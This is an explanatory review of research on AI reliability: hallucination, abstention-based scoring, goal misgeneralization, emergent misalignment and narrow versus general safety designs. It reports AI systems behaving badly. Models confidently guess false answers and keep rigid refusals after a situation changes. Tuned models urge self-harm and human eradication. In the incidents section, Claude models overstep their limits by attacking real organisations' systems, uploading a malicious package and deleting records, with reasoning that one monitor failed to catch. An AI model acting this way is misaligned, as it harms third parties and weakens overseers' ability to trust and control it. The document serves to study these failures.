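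When a question lies outside its knowledge, a general language model can say that it doesn't know, but it can also make up an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

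### Why pretraining leads to false answers

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, producing valid answers and recognizing them. Any language model can do the second task, because it gives every possible answer a probability, and someone can count the answers above a certain threshold as "valid". Suppose the test for this task is half valid answers and half random errors. The paper proves that

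share of false answers ≥ 2 × share misclassified − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own answers and real ones fall above the threshold. Pretraining should keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could reduce its training error just by rescaling its probabilities. So if a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the test, at least about 20% of the answers it produces will be false.

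Models can't reliably infer facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for example, so a model has to have seen it. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays a model has not seen. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all, and the share that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the share of future questions about unseen facts. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because his appears many times.

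The exact bound is lower, especially for small datasets:

share of false answers ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once and N is the number of examples. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to an error rate of s, so the estimate isn't far off.

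These results assume that the training data contain no errors, and the errors in real data would make matters worse. The results also apply only to models fresh from pretraining. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is badly calibrated in this sense. Breadth does not remove the problem either. More data will repeat some facts that appeared only once, but it will also add new rare ones, and people ask general models about a much wider range of subjects.

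Under some definitions, a true statement can count as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory defined a fact as any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. Benchmarks use their own definitions, so their hallucination rates are not interchangeable.

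### Why models keep guessing

Developers could use the training that follows pretraining to teach models to decline questions they can't answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper used this kind of scoring. The tenth gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer with some false details.

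Their proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. A model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3 (the paper has 2, apparently a slip), and 90% a penalty of 9.

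Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 questions. Each model has a 95% chance of getting any one of 60 questions right and a 20% chance on any one of the other 40. One model declines to answer the 40 hard questions, and the other guesses. On average, the first gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and the second gets 65 right and 35 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
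|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 65 |
| 1 | 54 | 30 |
| 3 | 48 | −40 |
| 9 | 30 | −250 |

A developer who chooses between these models by their score on an ordinary test will pick the one that guesses. This account of the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models the incentive causes.

### Measuring how often models guess

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a test that does penalize guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no access to the web, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or declined. The two main measures are

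hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or getting it partly right. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

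Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a revised version with 3,000 questions. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on it, at 68%, and an index of 46. The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model got 22% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it failed to answer correctly, was 22/32, or about 70%.

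Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is its percentage of right answers, then c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54, so it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its index was not among the top three, which implies it got fewer than half the questions right.

The table compares these results with some from the original version. The percentages of wrong answers and some other figures come from the same arithmetic.

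| Model | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 64% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 70% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
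| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | Under 50% | 4% | 2–4% | 46 or less |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of the original questions, although Fable's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. This is because there were many more questions that Haiku couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 but also declined fewer of those it didn't know, and the two effects cancelled out in the index.

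Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 9 points. If the penalty is more than about half the credit for a right answer, Carbon scores higher.

These questions are much harder than the ones most people ask. Jackson and colleagues tried each one on models from many companies to make sure the final set was difficult, so the figures are weak evidence of error rates in everyday use. As with ImageNet-A, this selection may also favour newer models whose mistakes weren't used to choose the questions.

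### Breadth and training for abstention

All these models had broad pretraining, yet their hallucination rates on v1.1 range from 4% to about 70%, so breadth alone can't determine how often a model confabulates. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models knew more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and that some small models scored better on the index than much larger ones.

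Rates can also change quickly within one company's models. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original questions, the same as two Gemini 2.5 models. The questions have changed since, but that probably doesn't explain most of the fall from 88% to 4%. The most likely explanation is that Google trained the newer models to decline when unsure. The companies haven't published enough about their training methods to confirm this, and part of the difference may come from how closely each model follows the instruction to admit ignorance.

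Other research suggests that later training affects whether models decline to answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Song and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make models less willing to refuse unanswerable questions. Presumably, training can also make them more willing to do so.

Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticized are changing. Artificial Analysis says that its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now bases 10% of a model's score on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on a low hallucination rate. With these weights, Gemini 4 Carbon gains about 2 points over Fable 5.1 from this test, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. But another 10% of the score comes from HLE-Diamond, which still marks each answer as simply right or wrong.

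### Longer conversations and web search

A model can easily decline to answer a short factual question, but people also ask for long explanations, where its knowledge may cover the main points but not the details. HalluHard tests such explanations with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model reads each answer and generates two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge finds and reads the full source, including PDFs where necessary.

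A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so even a true claim fails if the citation is wrong. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrongly said the set includes time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. For programming, the judge marks the whole response as a failure if it contains any invented package or function. The table shows failure rates for two models from late 2025, with and without web search.

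| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average, but the model did slightly worse on programming with search. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law with search.

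Search was better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones correctly. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, unsupported content fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models struggled partly because they couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Better tools might fix this, so these rates may not hold for current products. The rates also depend on an imperfect judge. On whether a source supported a claim, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

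Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. On tasks that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. On programming tasks, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

More capable models hallucinated less on HalluHard, where the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Model size had no consistent effect on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, but the two results are compatible because the benchmarks calculate their rates differently. HalluHard counts failures among all the claims a model makes, so a model that knows more does better. AA-Omniscience's rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so it mostly measures how often the model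 declines to answer those questions.

### Does broad pretraining help a model notice unfamiliar inputs?

A model needs some sign that an input is unfamiliar to decline at the right moment, and broad pretraining seems to help it detect one. In their 2020 study of BERT and similar models, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell text unlike its training data from ordinary text. The pretrained models did this better than the older models, many of which often did worse than chance. As with their accuracy results, differences in design may explain part of the gap.

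Large language models can also be good at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. However, multiple-choice questions have only a few possible answers, so good calibration on them doesn't guarantee good calibration on open questions.

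A model's ability to detect entirely unknown subjects may not help much with half-known ones, which are more common. Fan and colleagues compared the two in a separate experiment, using short questions about artworks and research papers. Some questions were about items the researchers had made up, while others used the same wording to ask about obscure real ones, such as works in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to give false answers about the obscure ones.

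Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves enough traces in the training data for a model to recognize its name but not to recall the details. A guess then has some chance of being right, so the scoring incentive applies. Broad pretraining makes more subjects familiar, but if Fan and colleagues are right, it may also increase the number that a model recognizes without knowing much about them.

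GPT-5.2 declined to answer considerably more often when it reasoned first, especially on obscure items, but reasoning first tended to make the DeepSeek models decline less often.

### Specialists that can decline

A narrow specialist can decline to answer. The simplest way is to set a confidence threshold and send the cases below it to a person. This is the same rule as in the scoring scheme above, with t set by how much harm a mistake would do. But it works only if the model's confidence is reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The cat and dog classifier at the start of this section was 95% confident about an X-ray, so a 90% threshold would not have stopped it. A threshold would also miss many of a ResNet-50's confident errors on ImageNet-O.

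Even a useful detector misses some unfamiliar inputs and flags some familiar ones. In an invented example, a hospital runs 1,000 scans through a classifier, and 40 come from a new type of scanner. The detector correctly flags 75% of these 40 and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 960. Doctors then have to read 78 scans, 48 of them familiar, while 10 unfamiliar scans still get an automatic answer. Setting the detector to flag fewer scans would reduce the doctors' work but let more unfamiliar scans through. How much detection reduces harm overall depends on what happens with both the 10 missed scans and the 78 flagged ones.

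For some tasks, being narrow lets a specialist system check exactly whether it covers a question, so it never confabulates. Kalai and colleagues describe such a system, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". An image classifier is also a specialist, but it has no exact check. Almost every photograph it receives is new, so it has to estimate whether the photograph is similar enough to those it trained on.

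It remains unclear how general models compare with specialists that have no exact check. AA-Omniscience and HalluHard compare general models only with each other. A fair test would give a specialist and a general model the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases, allow both to decline, and set them to decline equally often on the familiar cases.

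## When a general model fails in an unfamiliar situation, how harmful is the failure?

Accuracy, attack success and hallucination rates give every failure the same weight. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system also needs to know what its failures cost:

expected harm = Σ (chance of failure i) × (cost of failure i)

Suppose a narrow program for warehouse robots fails in 1 shift out of 100, and each time the robots stop, which costs $200. A general model fails in 1 shift out of 1,000, but the robots keep working and load the wrong goods all night, which costs $50,000. The general model fails a tenth as often, yet its expected cost is $50 per shift, compared with $2 for the narrow program. These invented figures show why a system that fails less often isn't necessarily safer. A failure tends to do more harm when the system remains competent, when nobody notices, and when many systems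 fail together.

### Skills that carry over when the goal does not

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure in unfamiliar situations. In a capability failure, the system no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

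Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is hard to see from the score alone, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected the moved coin 55.5% of the time, and the normally trained agent did so only 3.6 percentage points more often. That difference may just be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

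Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent pursuing R would behave this way. The second runs over fixed rules of behaviour d that need not serve any goal. η is how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device on average, so the agent appears to be pursuing a goal, but the wrong one. The researchers calculated these sums only for a small grid world because the calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun.

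The cause resembles a spurious feature in image classification. Reaching the right-hand end of the level coincided with the reward in training but did not cause it, and heading right was easier to learn than finding the coin. The agents had trained on a wide variety of computer-generated levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

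Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a capability failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that gets stuck. That is plausible, but CoinRun doesn't measure it, because an agent that misses the coin gets no reward whether it fell into the lava or ran skillfully to the wrong place. The CoinRun agent was also a narrow specialist, so general models are not the only ones that can fail this way. Broader skills would matter mainly because they would give a system with the wrong goal more ways to cause harm.

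### Safety rules that no longer fit the situation

Language models can also understand a new situation and still act as if nothing had changed. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of scenarios that differed only in an added update. In one example, a process is writing heavily to a company's file server when a routine compression job is due, and the cautious choice is to log it and wait. The update reveals that the process is encrypting thousands of files, so waiting is now harmful and the model should stop the process.

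Their measure of brittleness is

P(old choice after the update | old choice before the update)

If a model makes the expected choice in 90 of 100 scenarios and sticks with it in 27 of those 90 after the update, it scores 30%. Scenarios the model initially got wrong don't count, so the measure separates rigidity from general incompetence.

The 12 models' average brittleness rate was 32.4% on 351 safety scenarios, compared with 15.1% on two sets of common-sense questions altered in the same way. Every model was more brittle on the safety scenarios, but the difference ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Qwen3-32B to 56 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Models failed even where their accuracy before the update was high. In scenarios about dividing scarce resources, they chose correctly 93.8% of the time before the update, but kept the old choice afterward in 37.5% of the cases they had initially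 gotten right.

To find out why, Choi and Kwon examined 121 failed written answers from 11 of the models. All the models except Llama-3.1-8B took account of the update in every answer. In 76% of all the failures, the model rejected that type of action whatever the circumstances. It understood the new situation but did not adapt its rule about what to do. Choi and Kwon call this a form of goal misgeneralization. The comparison with CoinRun is loose, since they did not vary the training to find out what the models had learned.

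Some of this rigidity may be desirable. An attacker would also claim that the usual rule no longer applies, so a model that readily accepts such messages may be easier to manipulate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the type of action in all 21 of its failures, and in 67% of them it also treated the update as fabricated or manipulative. The other models, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, showed such distrust in only 3% of failures, so it explains little of the overall result. Whether a refusal was wrong can also be debatable. In one scenario, Claude refused to run a hidden process even though this meant losing a major research result. The study counted that as a failure, but many operators would prefer the refusal.

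### Narrow tuning with broad effects

A developer can also create a harmful failure while narrowing a general model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

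Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data. It can also arise without tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes cases in which harmful examples in a prompt affected a model's answers to unrelated questions. It also finds that presenting the examples as demonstrations to continue had a different effect from presenting the same text as a document.

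How far the effect spreads seems to depend on the tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the tuning data. The less similar the question, the less harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. This figure probably overstates how well similarity predicts the harm in a single answer, because they averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. Still, it is evidence that tuning does not turn the whole model "evil". Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

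There are other reasons to interpret measured rates carefully. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that tuning on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of a model's coherent answers misaligned, compared with the 4.0% it cites for a model tuned on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a model tuned on risky advice, and that further risky advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and more risky advice misaligned the model again.

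It is also hard to judge severity from a single rate. Domingues and colleagues tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate sometimes differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. Two models could each give misaligned answers 5% of the time, with one mostly flattering its users and the other helping them make weapons.

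A classifier trained from scratch to find insecure code can't fail this way, because it produces no answers on other subjects. A specialist made by tuning a general model can fail this way, and its developers may not notice if they test it only on its own task.

### Four incidents involving Claude models

The experiments described so far harmed nobody outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment.

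All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. The same outside partner built all the exercises. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

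| Model | What it did | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The most worrying case: it ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Reckless: it recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
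| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real | It tested whether the internet was real but misread the results |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary assessment |

PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

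Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that this description relied too heavily on the models' own account, and that the models had shown two forms of misalignment. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing (biased reasoning), and had pursued the task even where this could cause harm (recklessness).

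The main evidence of bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident on its own. They judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in its written reasoning in only about 1% of its steps. In reruns with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility more often but continued about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was real stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

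These failures caused harm because the models' skills worked just as well outside the exercise. A less capable model would probably have stopped when PyPI blocked its first attempts to register, but Mythos 5 tried many email providers until one worked. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The evaluation group METR is investigating independently.

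Anthropic's testing before release had not detected the problem. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It is uncertain how well those figures predict behaviour on real systems, because the newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

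### Errors on easy tasks

Predictable errors do less harm because people can guard against them. Suppose a system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a reviewer has time to check 100. The reviewer can catch all 20 if they fall among 100 recognizably hard cases, but only about two if they are spread evenly.

General models sometimes fail on tasks so easy that few people would think to check them. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, tests for such failures with 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones. In one question, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and related questions.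 Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the best of them as GPT-6.2 Astra, at just over 92%.

Part of this drop would occur even if errors were independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that were hard for AI models, keeping an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often models fail on everyday tasks, but they show that success on one attempt is weak evidence of success on the next.

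Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. A company could use this pattern to decide which outputs a person should check.

The test included no specialists, so it can't show whether their errors are easier to predict. An image classifier's limits aren't obvious the way a calculator's are. The cat and dog classifier labelled an X-ray "cat" with 95% confidence, so there was no warning of that error either.

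### One fault in many products

Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that everything built on a foundation model inherits its flaws. These shared flaws can make failures more harmful even if each product fails no more often. Suppose ten companies sell medical software, and any underlying model has a 5% chance of misreading scans from a new machine. The table compares ten independently built models with one model that all ten companies share.

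| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty products | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are faulty | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Some hospitals will probably have trouble if their products use independent models, but they can compare products and switch. Trouble is less likely when every product uses the same model, but if it happens, hospitals have no unaffected product to switch to, and agreement between products may hide the fault. However, one correction to the shared model can reach every product if the companies install it.

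Real systems fall between these extremes. Companies that share a model tune it differently, and tuning may remove a fault or leave it in place. The tennis-ball bias, for example, survived fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Separately built models can also share faults if they learned from similar data or in similar ways. So can specialists, since the Go expert who learned a strategy for beating KataGo used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

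For the same reason, using one language model to check another may add less protection than expected. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which had concluded that the internet was simulated, because its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour.

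### Harm from narrow systems

A narrow system can also do serious harm when people trust it outside the conditions it was tested and approved for. Being narrow limits what a system can do by itself, but people can still cause harm by acting on its answers. The eye-disease software that did worse in Thai clinics than in the laboratory had only one task, but a patient whose disease it missed could still lose their sight.

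A general model may also notice that something is wrong. In Choi and Kwon's safety scenarios, the models switched to the right action after the update 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the type of scenario. A program that always logged heavy disk activity and waited would never have switched.

Choi and Kwon also tested safeguards on 24 scenarios in which the cautious-looking action had become harmful, such as waiting while a robot arm swung towards a worker. Three filters that received only the proposed action, one of them a language model, caught none of the 24. A language model that also received the current sensor readings caught them all and blocked no correct actions. This is close to a best case, because the readings contained everything needed to recognize the danger. Still, the general model handled both ransomware and the robot arm, whereas a specialised ransomware detector would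 have been no use against the arm.

The nearest real example is Anthropic's internal research model, which stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. But when Anthropic reran the incident from intermediate points, the model continued attacking in most reruns.

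## Does the robustness evidence favour general systems over narrow safety designs?

Several proposals for safe AI limit what a system knows, which tasks it accepts or what it can do. If narrow systems are more brittle, such limits could cause accidents as well as prevent them. Someone who wanted to draw that conclusion from the robustness evidence would need an argument like this:

1. Brittleness causes accidents.
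2. Broad pretraining reduces brittleness.
3. Nothing narrower reduces it as well.
4. The added risks of generality do not outweigh the gain.
5. Therefore, safety favours general systems over narrow ones.

The argument is a reconstruction from claims by different people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) support premise 1 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warning that confident wrong predictions could be catastrophic in high-stakes decisions. For premise 2, OpenAI's researchers reported large gains for CLIP but left the cause open. Waymo makes a similar claim about driving in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). It trained part of its system using Google's Gemini and expects Gemini's world knowledge to help with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Premises 3 and 4 don't come from these sources, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

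Most of the robustness evidence concerns premise 2, and supports it mainly for inputs that resemble something in the pretraining data. The specialist that Feuer and colleagues trained on varied images matched a CLIP model on shifted images, which is a counterexample to premise 3. Hardly any of the evidence concerns premise 4. The meaning of "general" also changes, from the data a model learns from in premise 2 to what the finished system can do in the conclusion. Some of the best-known proposals for narrow systems limit only what the system can do.

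### Bounded tasks and tool AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes meeting the demand for advanced AI with many services that each do a bounded task, instead of one agent with open-ended goals. These services can have very broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is machine translation, which improves with knowledge of sport, history, chemistry and human motives. A translator with broad knowledge still takes in one piece of text and returns another. Its goal is only to translate that text, so acquiring money or computing power would not help it.

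Developers can also limit each service from outside. They can choose what information it receives, restart it from a saved copy so that it keeps no memory, or have independently built systems check its work. Drexler accepts that such measures "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling general agents, because services that can build any AI system could also build a dangerous agent. He also thought the practical incentives to build general agents were weak, but by 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading companies were increasingly focused on building them. Bounded services therefore probably won't become the norm just because they are convenient.

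*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), directly challenges premise 4. Aguirre worries about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Systems with only one of these, such as an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (capable), are the least problematic. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre would not build any with all three until developers can guarantee human control. A guarantee here means a probability of failure together with a reason to believe it. Mathematical proof can already provide one for short programs and simple properties, but Aguirre calls extending it to AI systems very ambitious.

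Aguirre's main argument is that people can still have the benefits of general AI later if they wait, whereas a disaster could be permanent. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm waiting does, and Aguirre admits that it would delay some cures. It also depends on how many accidents narrower systems cause in the meantime. Aguirre concedes that their narrowness may give them exploitable weaknesses. The Go programs that amateurs learned to beat had such weaknesses, but losing a game of Go hurts nobody, so AlphaGo would still be one of Aguirre's least problematic systems even if an amateur beat it.

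Others favour specialists because they expect better performance. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that a system with limited resources does best by concentrating them on one kind of problem, as AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem matters less in practice, because real problems have much more in common than problems drawn at random from all possible ones. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also recommend learning general knowledge from unlabelled data before specialising. Better performance on their own tasks would not show how well specialists handle unfamiliar inputs.

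*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that specialised models can offer guarantees that general training can't provide at any scale. That is plausible for a system that can check exactly whether it covers a question, like the database and calculator Kalai and colleagues describe, but not for narrow systems in general.

### Broad knowledge without broad agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its tendency to pursue goals, and its intelligence, which includes its knowledge. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control risks. A narrow agent has limited intelligence, and developers can also limit its actions, for example to driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. Their proposal, Scientist AI, keeps broad knowledge but removes the goals.

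Scientist AI would have two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and is simple. In an invented example, two equally weighted theories give a proposed action an 80% and a 0% chance of causing harm, so the average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0, or 40%. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, and a model that settled on the second would estimate the risk as zero. Scientist AI could therefore serve as a guardrail that blocks another system's action whenever the estimated chance of harm exceeds some limit. This design would reduce overconfidence, a form of brittleness, without letting Scientist AI act by itself.

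The 2025 paper is a research plan. Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and researchers had tried the relevant methods only in particular fields, on theories with short descriptions. A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Aguirre similarly suggests that pushing capability, generality or autonomy very far tends to increase the other two, so it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

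Breadth of knowledge and agency are still separate design choices, as these examples illustrate:

| | Returns an answer | Acts to achieve a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow knowledge | Scan classifier | Go program |
| Broad knowledge | Translator, Scientist AI | General AI agent |

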